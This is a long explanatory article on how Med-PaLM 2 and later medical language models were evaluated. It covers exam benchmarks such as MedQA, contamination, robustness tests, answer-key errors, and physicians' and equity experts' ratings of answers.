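The search also covered only the base model's training text and left out the fine-tuning examples. Jin and colleagues removed duplicates from MedQA and then split its questions at random, 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing. The 10,178 questions used to tune Med-PaLM 2 therefore come from the same exams and practice tests as the 1,273 it was scored on, and probably share their style and most frequent topics. Tuning on the training set is legitimate, because the benchmark provides it for that purpose, but it gives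 a model an advantage that may not carry over to other exams. The variant that scored 86.5% benefits most. Pal and colleagues split MedMCQA by exam, which makes the test harder.

Google could not run the same search for GPT-4 because its training text is secret. In comparisons of the two models' scores, the amount of overlap between the test questions and the training text is therefore known only for Med-PaLM 2.

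### Where "expert level" came from

Matias and Corrado first used the word "expert" for Med-PaLM 2, but the only threshold they gave was the pass mark. Gupta and Waldron gave no threshold. The Decoder's *Google's medical language model "Med-PaLM 2" enters pilot phase with first customers* (2023) reproduces Google's chart, which shows Med-PaLM 2 scoring above 85% and the other models below a line at 60%. Google Research later adopted the phrase "human expert level" on its project page.

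*Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2024) lists a passing score of 60% and a human expert score of 87% for MedQA. The exam variant fell about six questions short of the expert score, well within the margin of error, and the unified model fell 1.6 points short. The tables give no source for the 87%, so it is unclear who these experts were or whether they answered the same questions.

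"Expert" has a different meaning for the other sets. Liévin and colleagues give an expert score of 90% for MedMCQA, which matches the average that Pal and colleagues report for "merit candidates", the high scorers in the Indian exams. Med-PaLM 2 scored nearly 18 points below that average. The expert score for PubMedQA is 78%, which one medical student achieved without seeing the papers' conclusions.

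Claims about passing have the same problem. Gupta and Waldron called Med-PaLM 2 the first AI system to pass MedMCQA, with a score of 72.3%. But Liévin and colleagues use a pass mark of 50%, and two earlier models had already exceeded that. Flan-PaLM scored 57.6%, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, scored 62.7% in Liévin and colleagues' own tests in 2022.

"Expert level" therefore fairly described a score close to one published figure for experts on one exam. Google's posts didn't define the term even that precisely.

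### MedQA in late 2026

When Jin and colleagues introduced MedQA in 2020, their best system answered 36.7% of the US questions. GPT-4 went on to pass 90%, according to *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave the full test set to 14 models, with identical prompts and the temperature at 0:

| Model | MedQA score, % (95% interval) |
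|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.66 (93.3–95.8) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.66 (93.3–95.8) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.42 (93.0–95.6) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93.95 (92.5–95.1) |
| MedGemma 27B | 91.99 (90.4–93.4) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.91 (90.3–93.3) |
| MedGemma 4B | 85.55 (83.5–87.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.48 (64.9–70.0) |

Ten of the 14 models beat Med-PaLM 2's 86.5%, including Qwen 3.5 9B, which has only 9 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's family of downloadable medical models, matched the unified Med-PaLM 2 without any voting. The comparison included no Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 model, so these scores are not records for the whole field.

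The comparison also predates MedGemma 2, which Google announced on 3 December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as a model for building clinical tools on servers or offline devices.

MedQA can no longer rank the leading models, because the top four are within nine questions of each other and the best two missed 68 each. Scores on the other sets have changed less. The highest score on MedMCQA was 83.8%, on a sample of 1,000 questions, which is below the merit candidates' score. The highest on PubMedQA was 81.6%, slightly below Med-PaLM 2's score in 2023. Label noise may be limiting PubMedQA scores, which would explain why they have not improved in more than three years while MedQA scores rose by eight points.

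Contamination remains a concern, and outsiders can't check for it directly in most current models because they can't search the training text. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for it indirectly by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. Another model judged whether the result matched the original. Across MedQA, MedMCQA and a newer set called MedBullets, the two top scorers reconstructed about a quarter of the questions and the weakest model 9.3%. On average, the models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct.

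Some of this is probably inference, not memory. Anyone with medical training could guess from the four options that the Graves' disease question asked for the cause of an overactive thyroid. Singhal and colleagues had already criticised tests of this kind as inconclusive and preferred a direct search. The test is more useful for showing how little of the score depends on recognisable questions. Each model answered between 56% and 71% of the questions correctly but could not reconstruct them, and this was the largest group for every model.

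## What exam questions fail to show about a medical model

A multiple-choice exam does not involve treating patients, but licensing boards use the result to predict how a candidate will do with patients later. A high score tempts people to make the same prediction about a language model. Whether that prediction is justified depends on the exam's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its users take it to measure. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term from psychology, where researchers test for things they cannot observe directly, such as depression.

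### Why a pass means more for a person

The argument against relying on exam scores has four steps:

1. Medical practice requires abilities that a multiple-choice exam doesn't test, such as taking a patient's history.
2. In people, good exam scores tend to go with those abilities, because medical students acquire both during the same years of training.
3. A model learns from text, so it could have the exam knowledge without the other abilities.
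4. The same score is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a person.

Alaa and colleagues cite research on how people's licensing exam scores relate to their long-term professional success. The claim about models needs evidence too. If models with higher exam scores also did better on real cases, the exam would be a valid test for them, regardless of how they learned.

Alaa and colleagues checked this at a large academic hospital. They took MedQA questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, and matched each one with ten progress notes in which a doctor had recorded that drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". Then they measured how often seven models chose the same drug or diagnosis as the doctor. The last column includes only cases where the model had answered the matching exam question correctly.

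| Model | MedQA, % | Hospital cases, % | Hospital cases after a right exam answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 |

Alaa and colleagues describe a "modest correlation" between exam and hospital scores, but the coefficient for these seven pairs is about −0.06, which is close to zero. Seven models are too few to show whether the scores are correlated, since the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.7. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the hospital notes, which lowered its hospital score. Each model did 1 to 14 points better on the hospital cases that matched exam questions it had answered correctly. The exam therefore seems to measure something relevant, but these results give no reason to choose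 the model with the highest exam score.

Defenders of exams can reply that a low score still rules a model out. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) take this view in *ReMedQA*, where they call multiple-choice accuracy a necessary but not sufficient basis for assessing medical knowledge. Kucharski questions this view in *Benchmark bickering*, using the example of OpenEvidence, a company that announced its AI had scored 100% on the US licensing exam. Kucharski asks whether people would have seen a bad score as a weakness in the AI or dismissed the exam as unrepresentative.

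Cocchieri and colleagues' own results show that a low score can mislead. All six small models in their study scored 7 to 15 points higher on MedQA when they had to write an answer without seeing any options. Llama 3 8B rose from 61.4% to 72.2%, so with a pass mark of 70%, it would have failed the multiple-choice version and passed the written one. Lenient marking may account for some of the gain, because a written answer that matched no option could still count if another model judged it medically valid. A score near the 25% expected from blind guessing would still be a good reason to reject a model. But the leading models all score far above any plausible pass mark, so the exam no longer rules out any of them.

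### Taking away the right answer

A model that answers a question by reasoning should still get it right when the correct option is replaced with "None of the other answers". In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made this change to a sample of 100 MedQA questions. A clinician then checked that the new option was correct, which left 68 questions.

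All six models lost accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each answered 18 to 25 fewer questions correctly, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which model had which drop.

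A model that reasons could still score lower on the altered questions, although Bedi and colleagues argue that it would keep its score because both versions require the same clinical reasoning. In the invented question about the woman on methimazole, a test-taker can pick the white blood cell count by seeing that it is better than the other three tests. Without that option, the test-taker has to decide whether a throat swab is wrong or merely second best. People might lose marks on such questions too, and the study had no human comparison group. The gap between the reasoning models and the rest is more informative, because they all answered the same 68 questions.

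Cocchieri and colleagues ran a larger version on 1,259 MedQA questions, each in seven forms. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Form of the question | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4 | 91.4 | 83.1 | 65.7 |
| Right answer always in position D | 94.5 | 91.2 | 84.6 | 62.8 |
| Options without letters | 93.1 | 89.6 | 82.1 | 60.4 |
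| Options with Roman numerals | 90.3 | 92.5 | 83.9 | 64.5 |
| Pick the three wrong options | 93.9 | 83.0 | 73.7 | 42.5 |
| No options, written answer | 90.1 | 88.5 | 83.1 | 73.0 |
| Right answer replaced by "None of the provided options" | 72.4 | 58.1 | 41.7 | 4.7 |
| Correct in all seven forms | 65.9 | 47.6 | 34.0 | 2.5 |

No clinician filtered these questions. Bedi and colleagues kept only 68 of 100 after clinician review, so some of the altered questions here probably have a defensible answer among the remaining options. However, Llama 3.3 70B scored about 42% on both the filtered and unfiltered tests, so faulty questions probably don't explain most of the drop in its score.

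MedGemma's 4.7% is lower than the 11.1% of Gemma 3 4B, the general model it is based on. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training may lead models to answer as if one of the listed options is always right. Med-PaLM 2 may well do the same, since exam questions made up three quarters of its fine-tuning mixture.

Newer models still answer questions they should decline, though less often. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 failed to decline in 14.3% of cases when the right option was removed from 300 MedQA questions, and in 17.7% when necessary facts about the patient were removed. In five repeated runs with the right option removed, the average failure rate was 8.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 17.2% for GPT-5.5, 18.4% for Grok 4.3 and 26.8% for Opus 4.8. These rates depend partly on who judges whether a reply counts as declining. On MedMCQA, GPT-5.5's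 failure rate with the right option removed rose to 40.5%.

*CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models on questions with one, two or three wrong options and measured the gap between each model's accuracy and its readiness to choose "None of the Above". The paper calls this gap a "humility deficit".

### New orders, distractions and missing options

Reordering the answer options hardly affects a strong model's average score. GPT-5.5 scored 96.0% on the 300 MedQA questions in their original order and 96.7% after the options were shuffled. In *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics*, five models stayed above 80% when the options were shuffled. Weaker models can be strongly biased toward one position. The model tested in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) chose option A for 45.9% of MedMCQA questions, although A was correct for only 32.2%.

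A model's average score can stay steady while its individual answers change. GPT-5-mini scored at least 90% on six forms of the questions, every form except the one without a right answer, but it answered only 81.9% of the questions correctly in all six. This fits with *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a Microsoft study in which leading models changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt.

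*Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested models on MedQA questions, then added misleading context in follow-up messages. Accuracy fell by an additional 6–13.5% on questions from Steps 2 and 3 of the licensing exam, which deal with patient care, compared with Step 1, which covers basic science. Exam vignettes also usually contain only the information the candidate needs. Alaa and colleagues found far more medical concepts in real clinical notes, many of them irrelevant to the decision at hand.

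Studies disagree about how much models depend on seeing the answer options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options, average accuracy on MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. In Cocchieri and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini lost only 4.3 points on MedQA. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. Cocchieri and colleagues first discarded questions that make no sense without options, such as those asking for "all of the following except", which made up more than a quarter of MedMCQA. They also reworded the remaining questions and accepted valid answers that weren't among the original options.

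When GPT-5-mini was shown the answer options for MedQA items without the questions, it still chose correctly 44.1% of the time. In one case, the options were a foot brace, two operations and reassurance. The model guessed that the patient was a baby with an inward-turning foot, and correctly chose reassurance. That guess takes medical knowledge, but doctors don't have to choose among four options without knowing anything about the patient.

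### Questions with the wrong answer key

MedQA also contains errors. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google's paper on a later family of medical models called Med-Gemini, Saab, Tu and colleagues had at least three US physicians answer each test question, assess the official answer and flag missing information. They then repeatedly drew committees of three from the raters and counted a fault when all three agreed on it. On average, 3.8% of the 1,273 questions (about 48) lacked information, such as a figure or laboratory results, 2.9% (about 37) probably had the wrong official answer, and 0.7% (about 9) had more than one right answer.

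Such errors put a ceiling on the score that medical knowledge alone can earn. A perfect doctor would disagree with the 37 wrong answers in the key and score 97.1%. If this doctor also had to guess among four options on the incomplete questions and between two on the ambiguous ones, the expected score would be

1 − (37 + 0.75 × 48 + 0.5 × 9) / 1,273 ≈ 93.9%

The best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison scored slightly higher, at 94.66%. One innocent explanation is that the text of an incomplete question often contains enough clues for a good guess.

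Saab and colleagues report that Med-Gemini scored 91.1% on the full test and 91.8% without the faulty questions, so it must have given the official answer to roughly 80% of the faulty ones. Some of the physicians' objections may have been mistaken, but a model trained on questions from the same exams could also have learned to repeat the examiners' errors.

However, faulty questions don't explain most of a model's mistakes. Med-Gemini missed about 113 questions, and fewer than 20 of those were faulty by the unanimous standard. Excluding questions by majority vote removed up to 20.9% of the test but raised the score only to 92.9%. Errors in the test matter more when two models have close scores. Med-PaLM 2 beat GPT-4-base by five questions on a test with about 37 wrong answers in its key.

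### What the format leaves out

The methimazole question includes the name of the drug the woman takes. In a clinic she might mention only her sore throat, and the doctor would have to ask about her medicines. An exam question that supplies such details can't test whether a model would ask for them.

Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, tested models on cases revealed in stages. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that they gave 29 standardised cases to 21 general-purpose models during 2025, and that medical students scored the output at each stage against a medical manual. According to Technology Networks, every model reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the facts. The models did consistently worse at the earlier steps, when they had to list the possible diagnoses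 and decide what to test. The researchers still supplied each new piece of information, so the models never had to get it by questioning a patient.

MedQA also gives no credit for declining to answer. Suppose a test awards one mark for a right answer, deducts *c* marks for a wrong one and gives zero for "I don't know". A test-taker who is right with probability *p* gains on average by answering only if

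*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

MedQA doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers, so even a blind guess can only help a model's score. If a right answer earned one mark and a wrong answer lost three, answering would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% confident. Developers who select models by accuracy alone have no reason to prefer one that admits uncertainty. A program could sample several answers from a model and use their agreement as a rough measure of confidence. Med-Gemini did this to decide when to search the web, but it still had to choose an option at the end.

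Doctors must also act before they are sure of the diagnosis, and the best action may not follow from the likeliest one. The woman on methimazole needs the blood test even if a cold is likelier, because an unnecessary test does little harm and a missed collapse in her white cell count could kill her. An exam question about the most likely diagnosis doesn't test whether a model can weigh those risks.

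Marking only the option a model chooses does not reveal whether the references it gives in support are real or accurately described. *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a study of GPT-5 on a postgraduate orthopaedic exam, found that the explanations behind correct answers were usually sound, but that a third of the references GPT-5 supplied were invented or misrepresented.

### Should exams give way to clinical data?

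The computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in *NEJM AI* in 2025 that tests on clinical data should replace medical exam benchmarks. In an interview for Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Raji said that deploying systems based on unrepresentative tests "leads to a lot of hubris". Raji proposed asking clinicians how they work in practice, collecting the queries that people type during pilot projects, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail.

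Alaa, Raji and colleagues defend benchmarks in general but criticize the current ones. They found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models relied on public benchmarks built from exams. They propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own patient records and publish only the results, so that private data stays in the hospital. Developers would then use the benchmarks that did best in these checks.

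Some critics want to drop fixed benchmarks because medicine changes, or to measure a model's effect on doctors' decisions instead. Alaa and colleagues answer that most researchers cannot embed a model in a health system, while anyone can rerun a benchmark. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) address the problem of outdated benchmarks with MedEvalArena, a benchmark that researchers can regenerate.

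Testing on clinical data would avoid the artificial vignettes and printed answer options, but clinical data has no reliable answer key either. In their hospital test, Alaa and colleagues treated the answer in the doctor's notes as correct, so a model that disagreed with a mistaken doctor was marked wrong.

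## Physicians' ratings of answers to patients' questions

Google asked physicians and laypeople to judge Med-PaLM 2's written answers to patients' questions. Physicians rated the model's answers about as highly as doctors' answers when they saw one at a time, but favoured the model's on eight of nine criteria when they saw the two side by side. Only the second result appears in the abstract of the 2025 paper.

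### The questions, the writers and the raters

The single ratings used 140 questions: 100 from HealthSearchQA, 20 from LiveQA and 20 from MedicationQA. For the paired ratings, Singhal and colleagues added 1,000 questions drawn at random from the same collections and removed duplicates, which left 1,066. Most are short search queries, such as "Can incontinence be cured?" A display fault hid eight answers from the raters, so the comparison with physicians covers 1,058 pairs.

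The physicians who wrote the comparison answers had no time limit and could look things up. Google told them to write for a layperson of average reading comprehension but didn't specify a clinical setting, so they didn't know whether they were replying to a patient of their own or writing a leaflet for strangers. Google collected only one physician's answer to each question.

Fifteen other physicians formed the main pool of raters, three of whom had written answers for the earlier Med-PaLM study. Six worked in the US, four in the UK and five in India, in fields from general practice to cardiology and surgery. Nobody rated their own answers, and eight to ten weeks passed between writing and rating. The raters did not know who or what had written an answer, and pairs appeared in random order. Six laypeople in India, aged 18 to 44, also rated single answers for relevance and helpfulness.

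For each single answer, physicians filled in a form with 12 questions from the first Med-PaLM study. The form asked:

- whether the answer agreed with medical consensus;
- how severe any harm could be, and how likely;
- whether it showed correct comprehension, recall of knowledge and reasoning, and, in three separate questions, whether it showed incorrect examples of each;
- whether it contained anything it shouldn't, left out anything it shouldn't, or was wrong for a particular demographic group.

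Raters had to imagine somebody acting on the answer to judge its potential harm. Singhal and colleagues call these ratings subjective estimates because the study did not specify a patient or a use for the answers.

The form for comparing pairs of answers had nine questions, because it merged the six on comprehension, recall and reasoning into three. For each question, the rater chose one of the two answers or declared a tie.

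### One answer at a time

The 2023 preprint gives the percentage of single ratings in the best category:

| Judgement | Med-PaLM 2 | Med-PaLM | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with consensus | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.1 |
| No possible harm | 93.3 | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 95.5 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| Correct comprehension | 98.3 | 93.6 | 97.1 |
| Correct recall | 97.1 | 93.6 | 97.1 |
| Correct reasoning | 97.4 | 91.4 | 97.1 |
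| No incorrect comprehension | 98.6 | 94.3 | 97.1 |
| No incorrect recall | 93.3 | 82.9 | 95.0 |
| No incorrect reasoning | 96.2 | 88.6 | 96.4 |
| No inaccurate or irrelevant content | 90.0 | 81.4 | 97.1 |
| No important omission | 88.1 | 85.0 | 87.1 |
| No sign of bias | 97.1 | 99.3 | 97.1 |

In the preprint, Singhal and colleagues reported three significant differences, all in favour of Med-PaLM 2 over Med-PaLM, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. The journal version reports none because it applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, here 12, so a p-value has to fall below about 0.004. The stricter rule makes sense because, if two sources were equally good and the 12 tests were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 about 46% of the time.

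None of the differences between Med-PaLM 2 and the physicians was statistically significant, even at the looser threshold. The difference closest to significance (p = 0.076) favoured the physicians, whose answers contained less inaccurate or irrelevant material.

The study could easily have missed a real gap of a few points between the model and the physicians, so it doesn't establish that they were equally good. A score of 92% on 140 answers has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give it as their reason for running the larger paired study.

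The laypeople rated 64.3% of Med-PaLM 2's answers extremely helpful, compared with 17.1% for its predecessor, Med-PaLM. They said 89.3% of Med-PaLM 2's answers directly addressed the question, compared with 73.6% for Med-PaLM. The preprint's table of lay ratings doesn't include physicians' answers. In the journal version, Google also compared Med-PaLM 2 with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the 140 questions. Physicians rated the models similarly on most points but judged Med-PaLM 2's answers less likely to cause harm.

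### Two answers side by side

The paired ratings were far more decisive. The figures are percentages of pairs, and in the last five rows the chosen answer is the worse one:

| Which answer ... | Med-PaLM 2 | Physician | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| better reflects consensus | 72.9 | 11.8 | 15.3 |
| shows better comprehension | 56.9 | 9.6 | 33.5 |
| shows better recall of knowledge | 80.1 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
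| shows better reasoning | 73.0 | 8.4 | 18.6 |
| has more inaccurate or irrelevant content | 26.6 | 14.1 | 59.4 |
| omits more important information | 6.3 | 64.0 | 29.7 |
| is more biased | 1.3 | 4.3 | 94.3 |
| could cause more severe harm | 6.4 | 41.8 | 51.8 |
| is more likely to cause harm | 6.7 | 44.5 | 48.8 |

All nine differences have p-values below 0.001. Med-PaLM 2 did worse only on inaccurate or irrelevant content, where the physicians also had their largest lead when answers were rated individually.

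The eight wins are not independent evidence, because the same rater answered all nine questions about a pair and a general preference for one answer could affect every rating. Some wins are also much weaker evidence than others. On bias, the raters declared a tie in 94% of pairs, and the "win" comes from about 14 model answers and 45 physician answers.

### How both results can be true

Single ratings can show little difference between sources if more than nine in ten answers from each source get the top mark. A paired rating can separate two answers that are both good enough, and it did so using more than seven times as many questions as the single ratings.

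Suppose a doctor replies to the question about the mother with the sore throat: "Her thyroid tablets can lower her white blood cells. She needs a blood test today." A model gives the same advice but also explains what the test is for and lists the signs of a serious infection. Either reply could get top marks if rated on its own, but most raters comparing the two would say that the model's reply shows more knowledge and that the doctor's leaves more out.

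The ratings for omissions fit this account, because a second answer shows the rater what the first could have included. Raters found an important omission in 12.9% of the physicians' answers when they saw each answer alone, but when they compared answers in pairs, they said that the physician's answer omitted more in 64.0% of pairs.

The harm ratings are harder to interpret. When raters saw answers one at a time, they judged that 7.1% of the physicians' answers carried some possible harm. When they compared answers in pairs, they chose the physician's answer as potentially more harmful 41.8% of the time. If the two sets of questions are similar, at least four fifths of those choices involved answers that raters would have judged harmless on their own. The longer answer may have alerted raters to a missing warning, or they may have marked down the answer they liked less on every criterion.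 A clinic can't use the paired result to estimate how many dangerous answers to expect. The single ratings measure that directly, and the model had no advantage on them.

### The effect of length

Med-PaLM 2's median answer to the 140 questions was 794 characters long, compared with 565.5 for Med-PaLM and 337.5 for the physicians. The longest physician answer was 615 characters, so more than half of Med-PaLM 2's answers were longer than any physician's.

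A longer answer can include more facts, but it also has more room for errors and padding. The results closely match this pattern, since the model had its biggest lead on recall of knowledge and lost only on inaccurate or irrelevant content. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have improved the model's ratings.

Answer length can't fully explain the raters' preference for Med-PaLM 2. When asked for the best cure for typhoid, Med-PaLM replied in one sentence that there is no cure but that antibiotics can treat it. Med-PaLM 2 correctly called antibiotics the best treatment, then added a paragraph on fluids, rest and finishing the course. The rater preferred Med-PaLM 2's answer on every point except bias, where the two tied. That answer was much longer, but it also avoided the misleading claim that typhoid has no cure.

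Later studies found the same preference for model answers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (2026), clinicians who did not know the source of each answer rated a chatbot's answers 4.37 out of 5 on average and other clinicians' answers 3.58. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) found that chatbots equalled or beat physicians on expressed empathy in all but one study.

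Other recent work looks at length itself:

- *CLR-voyance* (2026), which introduced a model for hospital decisions, reports that raters chose the longer answer in 98.7% of 158 clear verdicts on spine cases and 77.9% of 272 on obesity cases. The paper attributes the spine figure partly to its own model, which wrote longer and more exhaustive answers. Against GPT-5 on the obesity cases, the longer answer won only 37.0% of the time.
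- *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) also found that the preferred clinical answers were longer, and that preference went together with worse ratings on safety.
- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examined language models as judges. In one set of medical questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after adjustment for which model wrote it.

These results make length a serious alternative explanation for Google's finding, but patients may have good reason to want longer answers. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (2025), patients considering weight-loss surgery rated the length of answers on a scale where 3 was ideal. Physicians' answers scored 2.4 (too short) and the model's scored 3.4 (slightly too long). Doctors seem to prefer shorter answers when they prepare them for use. In *Editing with AI* (2025), they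 changed 34 of 144 model-written answers, typically cutting them from about 356 characters to 264.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025) found more validation, praise for seeking help and structured text in chatbot answers than in physicians' answers. Google's raters were blinded, but they could have recognized the machine's answers by these features, as well as by length. This wouldn't necessarily have helped the model, since participants in the 2025 study saw more empathy in answers they believed a physician had written.

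The one-answer format in Google's study also prevented doctors from asking questions, such as which tablets the mother takes. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (2026), physicians' first replies to patients were often a series of questions, while chatbots listed possible explanations.

In the paired study, physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's long answers to other physicians' short ones. The study does not show how much of that preference would remain if the answers were the same length. The comparison would have been fairer if the physicians had written answers of about 800 characters, or the model had written answers of about 340.

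### How far the raters agreed

If raters disagree about what counts as a good answer, the average depends on who happened to do the rating. Three physicians rated each of Med-PaLM 2's 140 answers, and Singhal and colleagues measured their agreement with Randolph's kappa:

κ = (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Here *P* is the share of cases in which two raters gave the same mark, and *k* is the number of marks they could choose from. The term 1/*k* is the agreement expected if raters chose at random, with every mark equally likely. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was above 0.8, which the paper calls "very good", on ten of the 12 questions, and above 0.6 ("good") on the other two.

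Kappa runs high when nearly all answers get the same mark. Imagine two raters who check 100 answers for errors. Each flags three, but they flag different ones. They agree on the other 94, so *P* = 0.94, and with two possible marks

κ = (0.94 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.88

That counts as very good agreement, although the raters never agreed that an answer was faulty. The formula assumes that random raters would flag half of all answers. But two raters who each flagged 3% of answers at random would agree about 94% of the time.

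If Google's raters had given top marks at random, at the rates in the first table, kappa would have passed 0.8 on seven of the 12 questions. It actually reached 0.8 on ten, which suggests some real agreement, but less than "very good" implies. The two questions with the lowest agreement were about omissions and unnecessary content, where answer length matters most.

Krippendorff's alpha, another measure, estimates chance agreement from how often the raters actually used each mark. For the two imaginary raters it is about −0.03, or no better than chance. Singhal and colleagues rejected alpha because some faults were very rare in their data, which does make alpha unstable. If the two raters had agreed on one of their three flagged answers, alpha would have risen to about 0.32.

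None of this covers the paired study, which produced the main result. Each pair of answers in that study received one rating, and Singhal and colleagues did not assess how much preferences varied between raters.

### Questions written to cause trouble

Most search queries give a model little opportunity to do harm. Google therefore wrote 240 adversarial questions, 58 of them on general topics such as drugs, suicide and medical misinformation, and 182 on health equity, the absence of unfair and avoidable differences in health between groups of people. Four physicians rated each answer. The figures are again percentages in the best category:

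| Judgement | Med-PaLM 2 | Med-PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood of harm | 90.6 | 79.4 |
| No possible harm | 78.6 | 61.9 |
| Agrees with consensus | 76.9 | 58.5 |
| No inaccurate or irrelevant content | 84.7 | 65.1 |
| No important omission | 80.8 | 61.4 |
| No sign of bias | 96.4 | 87.1 |

Med-PaLM 2 scored better than its predecessor on all 12 questions on the rating form, with p-values below 0.001. Its answers were again longer, with a median of 964 characters compared with 518 for its predecessor. The raters still saw possible harm in more than a fifth of cases, compared with about 7% for ordinary questions.

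Google collected no physician answers to the adversarial questions, so the results show progress from one model to the next but not how physicians would have done. The discussion section of the 2025 paper states that raters preferred Med-PaLM 2 to physicians on adversarial questions as well, but the results section contains no such comparison.

The health-equity questions often contain misspellings or a biased premise, and some are barely phrased as questions. One of the better-written questions is why breast cancer kills more Black women than white women in the US although fewer Black women get it. Med-PaLM's answer mentioned late diagnosis and aggressive tumours. Med-PaLM 2's answer added that Black women may have trouble getting good care, which explains part of the late diagnosis.

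### What a closer look at bias found

The only question about bias on Google's form was whether an answer was wrong for some demographic group. An answer can be correct for every group and still blame patients for problems they can't control. In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases in large language models*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) replaced that question with a form that named six kinds of bias, including stereotypes, a lack of structural explanations and failure to challenge a biased premise.

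They also built EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 items in seven sets. One set consists of the 182 health-equity questions, another covers unequal care in the US, and a third covers tropical diseases. Two more contain pairs of questions that differ only in a detail such as the patient's race or location. People wrote one of the remaining two sets and Med-PaLM 2 generated the other, both building on 121 questions whose answers at least one physician had judged biased. Because the collection targets known weaknesses, its results don't measure how often bias occurs in normal use.

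Eleven physicians, nine health-equity experts and 262 US consumers rated answers for bias. The experts reported bias in 12.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to EquityMedQA, similar to the physicians' 14.1%, but in only 3.0% of its answers to ordinary search questions. But on a mixed set of 240 questions, where three people from each group rated every answer, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and the experts in 22.0%. Consumers reported bias more often than either group, and younger consumers reported it more often than older ones.

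These rates are well above those from Google's single question on bias. The new form may have helped raters notice more bias. However, because the form covered only bias, some raters may have used it to record other faults, a possibility Pfohl and colleagues raise.

Pfohl and colleagues describe agreement between raters as generally modest by Randolph's kappa and generally poor by Krippendorff's alpha on the same ratings. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) also reports low agreement on questions about care for seriously ill patients, with alpha for the presence of bias ranging from 0.09 to 0.35. People with different training and experience may notice different problems, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless.

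Some errors, though, are factual. Pfohl and colleagues gave Med-PaLM 2 nine questions from an earlier study of false beliefs about race in medicine. The model correctly rejected claims about race and brain size, but it repeated the myth that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness. It also recommended outdated formulas that adjust estimates of kidney function for race, and most raters reported no bias in those answers. Only one of five physicians and one of five health-equity experts flagged the answer about skin, so a majority vote in either group would have classified it as unbiased.

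## Questions from hospital doctors and grading by written criteria

Exam vignettes and search queries differ from the questions doctors ask at work. In the 2025 paper, Singhal and colleagues therefore added a pilot study of 20 questions that specialists at Stanford had raised while treating patients. According to the abstract, specialists preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to generalist physicians' answers 65% of the time, and raters found the model's answers as safe as the physicians'.

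### Twenty questions from Stanford

Between February 2017 and September 2018, specialists sent 100 questions to a consultation service at Stanford Medicine. A team there analysed the anonymised records of other patients and wrote a report in reply. Some reports influenced a patient's care or changed how the hospital worked.

For the pilot, the researchers first removed questions that nobody outside Stanford could answer, such as how often its doctors order a certain test, which left 66. Three clinicians then independently sampled a third of these across several specialties and resolved their disagreements to reach the final 20. None of the three had access to Med-PaLM 2, so they couldn't favour questions it answered well.

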